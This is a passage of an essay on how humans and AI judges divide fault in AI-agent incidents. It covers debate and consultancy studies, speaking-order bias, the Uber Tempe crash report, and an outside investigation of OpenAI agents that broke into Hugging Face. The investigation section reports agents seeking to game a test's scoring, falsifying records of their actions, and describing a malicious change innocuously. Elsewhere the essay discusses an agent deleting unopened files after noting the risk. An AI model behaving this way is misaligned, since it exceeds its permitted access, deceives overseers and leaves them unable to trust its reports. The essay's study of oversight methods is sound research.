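Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful changes by Sonnet and 75% of those by Opus. The two open-weight judges' failures were spread more evenly across the three types. Opus 4.7 was one of the voters and broke ties, so the exact shares may be somewhat off, but there is little doubt from the transcripts that over-trust happens.

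More checking didn't reliably keep judges from abandoning correct verdicts. In runs with more steps, the two Claude judges abandoned them more often and the open-weight judges less often. The experiment didn't set the number of steps, so harder cases may have led to both the extra checking and the extra errors.

The judges had some reason to defer to the expert. Without a note, they were wrong about a quarter of the time or more, and they had no indication that the expert was unreliable. A real reviewer's note would often be right, and even these artificial ones corrected some of the judges' errors, which is why Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed when the note opposed every verdict. But an unexplained opinion should carry little weight once a judge has counted the 200 records itself. The other three judges lost between 4 and 14 points of accuracy, even after including the errors the notes corrected.

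A further experiment comes closer to moving a camera, because only the note's place changed. Sonnet 4.6 read records of failed runs and marked which of seven or nine kinds of error each one contained, while the note claimed that all of them were present. When the note was in the system prompt, Sonnet marked 77% of the kinds it had left unmarked before. The figure was 66% when the note was in a user turn at the end of the record, 43% when it was in an assistant turn at the end, and 42% when it was scattered across 25 assistant turns. Giving the claim more space therefore didn't increase its effect, but whose turn it appeared in mattered a good deal. That fits poorly with the idea that the quantity of text about one party sways a judge, at least when the judge is a model.

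Text within the record can also affect a model judge's verdict. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that altering only an agent's reasoning text, while keeping its actions fixed, changes model judges' verdicts.

Brown and colleagues studied verdicts on success and failure, not on how to divide fault between an agent and its user. But real reviews often include preliminary opinions, such as a cheaper model's label or a colleague's comment. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the record overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, while the expert's note in the same comparison overturned 31%. Notes alleging failure also did more damage than notes alleging success in four of the five sets of tasks. If the folder case has a triage label of "agent error", a judge that reads the label may well check the log, find the user's instruction to stop asking about small things, and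 still blame the agent.

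## Arranging a debate about who was at fault

A judge who sees only a reviewer's note blaming the agent gets one side of the case. In a debate, the judge always sees a reply too, because a second advocate argues for the opposite answer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. The method rests on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, and developers reward the winner, models should learn to argue honestly.

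In consultancy, the judge hears from only one advocate but can question it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, use the standard version, in which the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time, so consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. It is also common outside the laboratory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. So is a researcher who asks the agent why her folder is gone and has only its explanation to rely on.

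### Two advocates and two cameras

Consultancy is like a tape that shows only one person, while debate is like the equal-focus view. People who saw a confession in that view gave ratings close to those of people who had only heard it. If the comparison holds, a debate should at least remove the advantage or disadvantage of being the only party in view.

The comparison fails partly because a camera records whatever happens in front of it, while an advocate chooses what to show. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that when people acted as consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opposing advocate can correct this only if they find the missing evidence and have a reason to use it. Banning false statements isn't enough either, because the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge interprets it, as *When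 Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues. In the folder case, "the user disabled the safeguard" and "the user changed a setting last week" are both accurate descriptions of the same event.

An advocate also changes which party gets attention. The user's advocate will talk mostly about the agent: its remark about the risk, the files it never opened, the delete command. A consultancy run by the user's advocate is therefore closer to a camera pointed at the agent. Two advocates with equal time give the parties roughly equal attention only if each concentrates on the opposing party's conduct. If the agent's advocate spends its time defending the agent's reasoning and hardly mentions the user's instructions, both halves of the debate will be about the agent.

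In nearly all of the experiments, judges had to decide which of two answers was true. These experiments can show whether debate helps a judge find a fact, but not how judges divide blame once they agree on the facts.

### Debate with human judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people who already had opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them whether specific claims about the disease were true. Judges answered, then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, then answered again. The study ran 448 sessions of each kind.

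| Judges' prior view | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. About half of that gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate. Among sceptics the gap was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2), so the experiment doesn't establish that debate made them more accurate than consultancy did.

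In the consultancy sessions, a lone advocate strongly influenced judges. They agreed with the consultant's position in about 50% of sessions before hearing from it and in about 73% afterwards, although the consultant was wrong in roughly half of them. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it about half the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Consultancy is the closest parallel in the debate research to a camera angle that favors one party, though the consultant supplied arguments and citations as well as emphasis.

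*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar comparison on less familiar subjects. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Each human judge saw only one case, and about half the judges began with a false general belief about its subject. The project's 507 participants were spread over five experiments, and the reported percentages imply about 92 judges in the main debate experiment and 80 in the consultancy one.

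Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), while accuracy changed little with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement is evidence for debate, but the judges in that group started below chance and ended only modestly above it. They also started ten points below the consultancy group and finished nine points above it, and with so few judges that final difference could easily be chance. The evidence that debate helped these judges is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beat consultancy.

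Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result in *Confirmation bias*. They told 192 people that a model was usually but not always right, then let them discuss difficult questions with it. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This gave no overall advantage, although it improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. Either the arguments reduced accuracy on the other questions, or the gain was too small to show in the total. Hearing both sides seems most useful when the judge would otherwise accept the model's wrong answer.

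### Debate with model judges

Kenton and colleagues ran nine tasks with models as judges, and debate beat consultancy on all of them. Its advantage over having no advocates depended on the task. When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, debate usually helped, but every judge did better still when it read the article itself. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate gave little or no advantage over asking the judge directly.

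In a 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, the effect of debate depended on the judge. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so the debaters had little to add. A model's training won't have covered what happened in a particular researcher's folder, so a fault dispute is more like the tasks with a hidden article, where debate helped but reading the source helped more.

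Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions that predict when debate succeeds. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic assessed it and was free to agree, and a weaker model then gave the verdict. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges tended to summarise its objections as testimony. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the failure looks like the over-trust that made judges abandon correct verdicts after reading an expert's note. Rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

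### Who speaks first

An equal-focus tape shows both people at once, but readers of a debate read one side first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories and chose the culprit. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The paper concludes more generally that manipulative rhetoric can sway human verdicts even within a debate.

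The 22-point gap may overstate the effect of order. Each story ran in only one order, with the correct side first in two stories and second in the other two. If the stories with the correct side first were easier, some of the gap would come from that difference. Separating the two effects would require running every story in both orders.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between debates in which both sides wrote simultaneously and debates in which the second speaker could answer the first within the same round. That result is now old and involved only model judges. It also concerns a different comparison, since one side's argument appeared first on the page in both formats. The study measured average accuracy, which can stay the same even when judges favour one position. If the correct side is equally likely to appear first or second, a judge who favours the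 first speaker gains as much accuracy on some questions as it loses on others. Kenton and colleagues did find that their judges often favoured one position, and more so in debate than in the other methods.

Studies also differ on which speaker the order favours, if either. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, staged debates on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion before a model judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker, who could answer an opponent's last argument without facing a reply. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, by contrast, reversing the order in which two model personas spoke did not significantly change their confidence or how often they reached agreement.

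The experiment closest to a debate about fault had no separate judge. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models discuss who was to blame in 1,000 contested everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. When two models gave their first verdicts independently, GPT-4.1 later revised only 3.1% of its verdicts against one opponent and 0.6% against another. When the models spoke in sequence, it tended to conform to verdicts it had already seen. A low revision rate may therefore only reflect that the model gave its first verdict before seeing any others.

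The obvious remedy is to show half the judges one order and half the other. Suppose, for simplicity, that order explained the whole gap between 63% and 41%. Of 200 judges split evenly, 63 + 41 = 104 would be right:

(63% + 41%) / 2 = 52%

Balancing the two orders removes the slant, because one raises accuracy by 11 points and the other lowers it by 11. The average accuracy is then 52%, barely better than a coin toss.

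Balancing the speaking order is still worth doing. Suppose a similar lean toward the first speaker applied to the folder case, and 52% of judges blamed the agent with the order balanced. Then 63% would blame it when the user's advocate spoke first, and 41% when the agent's advocate did. If every judge heard the same order, the choice of order would decide the majority verdict.

### A procedure for the folder case

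No experiment has tested a complete procedure for debating whether an agent or its user was at fault. The procedure below combines features that the evidence supports, some only indirectly.

1. **Build one evidence file and give all of it to everyone.** In the folder case, it contains the request, the user's earlier messages in her own words, the relevant settings, the reasoning trace, the commands and the closing message, with a number on each item. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for handling agents in tort law, likewise treats the complete timestamped log as the main evidence. Judges need the file too, given how much better Kenton and colleagues' judges did when they could read the source. An advocate can then emphasise an item but cannot hide it.

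2. **Ask each judge for a first verdict on the file alone.** As with a reasoning trace, comparing it with the final verdict shows how far the judge moved.

3. **Assign one advocate to each party.** The same model should play both, so that neither party gets the better debater. Each writes an opening statement of up to 200 words, without seeing the other's, and then a reply of up to 100 words, again at the same time as the other. The limits are only suggestions, but they must be equal, for the same reason that a display shift in a pairwise rating cancels only when it affects both responses equally. Every factual claim cites a numbered item, and software checks that quotations match the file. Advocates may concede facts. One reply is probably enough, since extra rounds added nothing measurable for model judges, although nobody has shown this for people judging fault.

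4. **Offer more answers than "agent" and "user".** The form should also allow shared fault, developer fault and "cannot tell".

5. **Show each order to half the judges.** Simultaneous writing makes this possible, because the organiser can swap the statements without making a reply appear before the argument it answers. Each case needs both orders. Putting the user's advocate first in one case and the agent's advocate first in the next would mix order with the difficulty of the cases.

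6. **Collect final verdicts separately, with a confidence rating and the item numbers that decided each one.** Asking for item numbers encourages judges to check claims against the file. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, combining human judges' independent votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after a debate added nothing.

The extra answers matter because a debate between two sides can hide a third party's responsibility. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request. It asks whether responsibility lies with the agent, the developers who gave it unrestricted access to the system, or the provider whose training left it vulnerable to this kind of pressure. In the folder case, somebody decided that the agent could delete unopened files without confirmation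 once the user had switched off one setting. If the form names only the agent and the user, judges have nowhere to record who else was responsible for that decision.

If the developer is added to the form, it will have no advocate, so both sides may find it convenient to blame the developer, or both may ignore it. The organiser can put the developer's relevant choices in the evidence file, including the default permissions and any warnings the program displayed, and ask every judge about them directly. A third advocate would be fairer when developer fault is a serious possibility, but would require more speaking orders, since three advocates can speak in six different orders.

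Shared fault needs a definition as well, or judges will use it to avoid a hard choice. A judge who chooses it should have to name something that each party ought to have done differently. In an example from *Acting with AI*, a user asks an agent to arrange speaking access or meetings at Davos, and the agent commits to a five-figure sponsorship. The user chose the goal and the agent chose the means, so under the paper's proposal the user's liability depends on whether the user controlled those means or knowingly approved them. It also matters whether the interface gave the user a meaningful chance to check the commitment first. In the folder case, the question is whether an instruction to stop asking about small things approved the deletion of an unopened folder.

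Some cases don't need a debate, and holding one could make a weak case look like a reasonable alternative. If the user had written "wait for my approval before you delete anything", and the agent had read that message and deleted the folder anyway, the agent's advocate would still get 300 words, the same as the user's advocate. When nearly all judges reach the same first verdict from the full file and cite the same items for it, the organiser can skip the debate and use advocates only for cases in which the judges disagree.

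## Reviewing an incident without favouring one party's record

A debate about fault needs one evidence file that both advocates can cite. Someone has to assemble it after the harm from whatever records exist, and those records rarely cover each party equally well. An agent's program may save every command automatically, often with the reasoning trace. The user has only a few messages and whatever she remembers. The developer's decisions, such as which tests to run before release, are recorded in internal documents that an outside reviewer may never receive.

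In the folder case, the reviewer might start with several pages about the agent, a paragraph about the user and nothing about the companies behind the product. The agent is the most visible party because its program keeps the best records. The camera experiments don't show whether being more visible would count against the agent, since a log can show it from outside or from its own position. But a reviewer who can read every step the agent took will probably find it easier to think of things it could have done differently.

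The records also date from different times. The agent wrote its trace before the deletion, when nobody knew that the transcripts would be lost. The user recalls what she was thinking afterwards, when she knows which folder mattered.

### Who else is in the story

How much people see the user as a cause can depend on which other parties the account describes. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking stories, participants rated the AI as more of a cause than the user when the AI chose the method (80.4 out of 100 against 42.2 in the first experiment). They rated the user higher when the user had ordered the hacking (82.0 against 62.2 for the AI). That reversal makes sense because the user had acted differently. Other versions kept the user's request the same and changed the rest of the story.

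| Version in which the AI chose to hack | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 42.2 | 80.4 | – |
| User wants the money for a political campaign | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| Developer added, no campaign | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| AI described as two components, no campaign | 25.0 | 68.7 (language model), 78.4 (tool that acts) | – |

Carro and Lagnado compared the campaign version with one that added a developer who had failed to run adequate safety tests. They reported that adding the developer lowered the user's rating but not the AI's. This looks like a viewpoint effect, since the user's request was the same and the developer drew some of the attention.

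The evidence for this is thin. The AI's rating also fell, by about 6 points, which was not significantly different from the user's fall. The first experiment is a closer comparison because its story didn't mention a campaign either. Compared with that experiment, the user's causality rating fell by only 4 points, although the user's blame fell by about 9, from 45.0 to 36.4. However, the developer version also said that the user had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which counts against the user and may have hidden a larger fall.

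The evidence for the effect of splitting the AI into two components is stronger, although it also comes from comparing separately recruited groups. The user's rating was 25.0, 17 points lower than in the first experiment. The paper reports that the AI's rating fell to 68.7 and describes this as the average of its two components, but 68.7 is the language model's rating alone. The average is 73.5, so the split lowered the user's rating much more than the AI's.

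These changes did not lower the causality rating of a user who had clearly done wrong. When the user ordered the hacking, it was 82.0 with the AI alone, 85.7 with a developer in the story and 88.7 with the AI split in two. The choice of which parties to include may therefore matter most when the user's conduct is ambiguous, as it is in the folder case.

Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that an AI told a man to "generate money quickly" and he decided to hack the bank. He received a causality rating of 92.7, compared with 79.5 for the AI that had made the same choice. The AI that gave the vague instruction received 27.4, compared with 50.9 for the user who gave it. People may have good reasons for rating the human higher in both roles, such as believing that a person is freer to refuse. A reviewer can still use the reversal as a check by asking whether they would describe the deletion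 the same way if a human assistant had run the command.

### Two cameras in Tempe

The causes of an accident can extend well beyond the people on the recording. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its final report as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

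Uber had fitted one camera facing the operator and another facing the road. The cabin video shows the operator looking down towards her phone for long stretches of the trip, including most of the last six seconds before the impact. The road video shows the front of the vehicle hitting the woman as she crosses. Someone who had only these recordings would blame the operator and the woman, but the board named six causes, most of which neither recording shows.

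| Cause the board named | Cabin video | Road video | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator failed to monitor the road and the system (probable cause) | Shows it | – | Phone records of a streamed television show |
| Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks | – | – | System data and design |
| Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators | – | – | Uber rarely reviewed operators' behaviour |
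| Uber's lack of measures against operators' overreliance on automation | Shows a result of it | – | Uber had gone from two operators per vehicle to one |
| Pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired | – | Shows the crossing | Blood tests, road layout |
| Arizona's insufficient oversight of vehicle testing | – | – | State rules |

Much of the missing evidence came from the driving system's own data. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for a second without alerting the operator. Uber designed it this way because it worried about false alarms. Uber's setup also deactivated Volvo's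 built-in collision warning and emergency braking.

The board called the operator's distraction the probable cause and the other items contributing factors. It had good reason to take her conduct seriously, because it concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The case is therefore not evidence that the cabin camera misled anyone. But the footage could not show that Uber seldom reviewed such recordings, even though the company had the means to check on its operators.

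The woman who died left no log, and investigators could not determine how she had reached the strip of land between the two carriageways. They could still describe the site, where a brick pattern looked like a path, there were signs directing pedestrians to use the crosswalk, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. When a user has few records, a reviewer can likewise reconstruct the screen she saw, including its warnings and the options available to her.

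Early accounts of an incident can emphasise a different party than the final report does. According to METRO Magazine's *NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal Uber self-driving car crash* (2018), the preliminary report described the pedestrian's dark clothing and her failure to look towards the vehicle until just before impact. Because it was preliminary, it named no probable cause. The final report, 18 months later, listed her conduct after the operator's and Uber's among the causes. Accurate details can still give a lopsided picture when they arrive first, and a misleading preliminary note can overturn a model judge's correct verdict.

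### Knowing how it ended

The board's table of system data labels each event with the number of seconds before impact, which nobody involved could have known at the time. At 5.6 seconds, the driving system had registered the woman as a vehicle that was not in its path. The table lists how the system classified her at each moment, next to what it did. Without that column, a reader would picture a pedestrian in plain view throughout and wonder why the car kept going.

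Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. It is hard to avoid in incident review, because the harm is usually the reason for the review. In the folder case, the loss of the transcripts makes the agent's remark that "old exports" might still be in use look like a prediction. But the agent may write similar remarks about many folders that contain nothing of value. If it does so before 200 deletions, and four of them destroy something the user needed, then only 2% of the deletions with such a remark cause harm. A reviewer who sees only those four will find the remark in every case.

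Even a 2% risk might make the agent's conduct careless, since answering a question takes the user a few seconds and the files may be irreplaceable. The reviewer needs to argue this from the risk at the time, without treating the loss as proof that the risk was high.

Hindsight is also a problem in experiments on blame. Participants who read Carro and Lagnado's stories in which the AI chose to hack learned at the start that it had succeeded. In the first experiment, participants gave the user 38.1 out of 100 for foreseeability, although the user had asked only for quick money. Nobody rated foreseeability before learning about the hack, so the study can't show how much of that figure comes from hindsight.

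People also struggle to trace an outcome back to the decision that caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people playing a naval strategy game. Each minute, players divided their aircraft between attack and defence after hearing from two AI advisers, one for each. After a failure, players often misidentified the decisions responsible and tended to blame one of the advisers. The study had no comparison with immediate results, so it doesn't show that the delay caused these errors. Players were also judging their own games. But a reviewer who works backwards from a loss has a similar problem, and may be tempted to stop at the delete command because it happened last.

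### What METR's investigators could read

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an outside review by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

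The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had earlier described the agents' goal as stealing test solutions. After reading the agents' reasoning and messages, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so they looked for a way to make the scoring program pass them anyway.

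A list of actions might not have separated these motives, because an agent could search the same places for either reason. The reasoning traces added relevant information, although they may not reflect what drove the agents. Somewhat reassuringly, agents that wanted to falsify the record of their actions didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning traces, though the investigators were not sure why.

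The investigators said where their file was weak:

- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and the whole set covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on their main message board.
- About 7% contained entries that agents had falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
- The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

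Three people had far too much text to read, so they gave much of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. They found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change an innocuous description, and the model's write-up didn't make the deception clear. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change.

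This resembles the body camera result, in which viewers who saw events from the officer's position judged the officer more leniently. But the observation here comes from one investigation, and a model might also be lenient towards agents that share its training. Either explanation is a reason to have a different model do the reading and to have people check the passages the verdict depends on.

The choice of excerpts also affects how an incident looks to a reviewer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes agents reacting with great excitement, including "OH MY GOD!" when one found the others. In the comments on the LessWrong version, a reader asked whether such language was typical. One of the investigators replied that excitement seemed common, but that they had been more likely to look at moments when agents made large advances. Vivid quotations may also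 make the agents seem more like they have minds, which Joo's experiments linked to a modest increase in blame.

The largest imbalance came from the scope. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models, their instructions, and what they did, thought, concealed and shared. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed. The test had contributed, since its creators estimated that 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the permitted way. The investigators did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

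OpenAI's own report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), covers what happened before and after the attack. Independent investigators therefore documented the agents in great detail, while the account of the company comes largely from the company itself. Some LessWrong commenters objected to this, and one called for access like the NTSB's. OpenAI did invite the investigators back twice and give them more data, and they state that, apart from what they note in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Even with this access, the outside review was never meant to collect the evidence about training and safeguards that anyone would need to divide fault between the agents and OpenAI.

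### Excerpts in a lawsuit

In a lawsuit, each side chooses what to quote. Carro and Lagnado mention two American cases in which the families of teenagers who died by suicide blame chatbots, Character.AI's in one and OpenAI's ChatGPT in the other. In the second case, brought by the family of Adam Raine, OpenAI said in November 2025 that the complaint had used selective portions of his chats that needed more context. It said it had supplied that context in its response and had given the transcripts to the court under seal.

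Sealing the conversation protects a dead teenager's privacy, but without the full text, the public can't tell which side's selection from it is fairer. Even a judge with the full transcript has only part of the evidence needed to decide who was at fault. Carro and Lagnado point out that parental oversight and the role of public authorities could also be considered, and a chat log contains little information about either. It also doesn't record what the company knew when it designed the product.

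An incident reviewer can reduce the first problem by requiring every quoted message to come with the messages immediately before and after it, and by letting each party add passages that the other left out. Addressing the second problem requires records from outside the conversation.

### One timeline with a column for each party

The reviewer can start by listing the parties before reading any logs. For an AI agent, these are usually the user, the model, the developer that trained it and the operator whose program it runs in. One company may be both developer and operator, but the two roles involve different decisions. The reviewer then asks all the parties for records and puts these on a single timeline, with a column for each party.

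Each entry states what the party did, what it knew at the time, and whether the evidence was recorded then or comes from a later interview. Entries should be about the same length, with links to the full records, so that a party with a thousand lines of log doesn't fill most of the page. Where evidence is missing, the reviewer writes "gap" and the reason, if known. The reason matters because, as METR's investigation shows, a container reset, a company's redaction and an agent's falsification leave different kinds of doubt.

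Here is the folder case, supposing that the user made her request at 15:00 and hadn't told the agent about the transcripts.

| When | User | Model | Developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | – | – | Gap: what tests showed about deleting unopened files | Decided that one setting would remove the confirmation step |
| Last week | Switched off delete protection. Gap: whether she read a warning | – | – | Recorded the change. Gap: what the warning said |
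| 14:00 | Complained about confirmations and told the agent to stop asking about small things | Received the messages | – | – |
| 15:00 | Asked for the clean-up. Knew that the folder held the only copy | Had the request and earlier messages. Gap: whether it could read the protection setting | – | – |
| 15:01 | Gap: whether she saw the agent's remark | Listed the folder and opened nothing. Wrote that "old exports" might be in use and that it could ask | – | Gap: whether the program displayed the remark |
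| 15:02 | – | Ran the delete command | – | Carried it out without confirmation |
| Outcome | Lost the transcripts | Reported a tidy folder | – | – |

The table uses clock times instead of a countdown to the loss. To limit hindsight, a second reviewer who hasn't heard how the case ended can read the first five rows and write down what each party should do next. If that reviewer says the agent should ask before deleting "old exports", the criticism of the agent doesn't depend on knowing what was inside. This works only if someone keeps the outcome out of the case title and the covering email.

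The reviewers then list the causes before discussing blame. The NTSB offers a partial model, since it names causes but does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Calling one cause "probable" and the others "contributing" still ranks them, and readers can easily take the ranking as a verdict. An AI incident review can leave its list unranked and write each cause as a change that would probably have saved the files:

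- the model asks about "old exports" or opens it first;
- the user keeps a backup, leaves the protection on or mentions the transcripts;
- the operator's program requires confirmation before it deletes an unopened folder;
- the developer trains the model to ask in such cases, if its tests had revealed the problem.

The reviewers wait until then to open any triage label or earlier opinion and to consider blame. On this record, the model deserves the largest share. It had written down the risk, asking would have taken seconds, and the user's instruction covered only small things. The user is also to blame, though less so. She alone knew that the folder held the only copy, and she had removed a safeguard.

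The developer's and the operator's shares of the blame remain undecided. A reviewer who had started from the agent's log might have assigned them no blame because their columns are nearly empty. The operator could probably fill at least three of the six gaps from its own records: what the warning said, whether the model could read the setting, and whether the program displayed the remark. If the warning said only that the agent would "work faster", some of the user's share should move to the operator. If it said that deletions would be permanent and unconfirmed, her share should grow. Until the operator answers, the reviewers should record "cannot tell" for its share on the form and treat the other shares as provisional.

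## Testing whether a display shifts blame

Nobody has shown that overseers divide fault more accurately with a timeline that has a column for each party than with a raw log, although the timeline looks fairer. A project can test this by showing comparable groups of overseers different displays of the same cases. Some of the cases need a known answer, because otherwise the test can show that a display shifts blame but not whether the verdicts got better or worse.

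### Cases with a known answer

People can reasonably disagree about the folder case, so it can't measure accuracy. Small changes to the story put the fault in a definite place:

| Who is at fault | What happens |
|---|---|
| User only | She writes that "old exports" is backed up on another drive. It isn't, and the agent cannot see that drive. |
| Agent only | She asks the agent to delete "cache" and leave "old exports" alone. It deletes both. |
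| Both | She asks the agent to delete "the old folder". Two folders fit, and it picks one without asking. |
| Neither | She asks the agent to delete "cache", and it does. The disk then fails and "old exports" is lost. |
| Disputed | The original case. |

The "neither" case catches raters who blame somebody whenever there is harm.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to plant a fault in the instruction. It uses 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 tasks, many of them clean-up jobs such as deleting stale branches of a code project. The files, tools and correct action stay the same, while the instruction ranges from naming the exact target to calling it "the old one" when several things fit. A program compares the files before and after each run, so nobody has to judge whether the agent touched the wrong thing. Agents hit a wrong target or went further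 than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent. An agent that guesses when it could have asked is also at fault, so vague requests belong in the "both" row.

Bad advice usually belongs there too. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a confident but wrong suggestion to tasks that remained solvable, and agents' scores fell by up to 46.7%. Even when the researchers told agents to always follow the suggestion, the agents solved 50.2% to 60.6% of one set of coding tasks, because running the software's tests exposed the mistake. An agent that fails by following bad advice could therefore often have noticed the problem. The researchers also found that agents sometimes restated the user's wrong idea in their reasoning as their own hypothesis. A rater who saw that reasoning without the user's message would attribute the user's mistake to the agent,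 so a test set should include a few such cases.

The project plants a fault in the agent's conduct by keeping the instruction clear and altering one action. Lim and colleagues checked by hand every error they inserted. They had started with 140 problems and kept the 27 for which all six of their formats gave the correct answer. The project should likewise write more cases than it needs, have a separate group read the complete records, and drop any case where that group rejects the planted answer.

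Planted faults can be easy to find for reasons that don't apply to real ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined a benchmark whose makers had caused errors by adding an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. In one set of runs, the steps after the error contained no reasoning, so picking the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, reading the whole run, found it 58.8% of the time. In a display test, only raters who saw the trace could notice a pattern like this. They would find more of the planted faults, and the trace would appear to improve accuracy even if it was useless in real cases.

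A project can check for seams by testing whether a simple word-counting program, given one step at a time, picks out the faulty step. It should also include some natural failures and report them separately. On another benchmark, Xu and Gao found that such a program located 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. Both scored 50.3% on the benchmark's mixture of the two, which hid this difference. People have to decide who caused a natural failure, and they don't always agree. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), independent annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 on which component was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

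A display will probably shift blame most easily in disputed cases. When Li and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write logs of such cases, they told it never to let the user complain or the agent explain itself, and to end each log as soon as the agent delivered the flawed result. This keeps the characters' own opinions about who is to blame out of the logs.

### One experiment on content and one on prominence

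In the first experiment, every rater sees the request, the agent's actions and the outcome. Separate coin tosses decide whether a rater also sees the reasoning trace and whether they see the user context, which produces four groups. Comparing the groups shows the effect of each addition and whether one changes the effect of the other. Suppose raters give the model 50 points of fault out of 100 when they see neither, 62 with the trace alone, 45 with the context alone and 49 with both. The trace then adds 12 points without the context but only 4 with it, perhaps because the agent's failure to ask looks less careless once raters know that the user had complained about questions.

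This experiment helps a project decide what to show, but it can't isolate a view effect, because adding the trace supplies facts as well as making the agent more prominent. The facts alone can make judges much more accurate. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark on which giving judges full traces, instead of only the agents' outputs, improved failure attribution by up to 76.5%.

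The second experiment gives everyone the complete record and changes only how it looks:

- **Order:** the trace comes before or after the user's messages.
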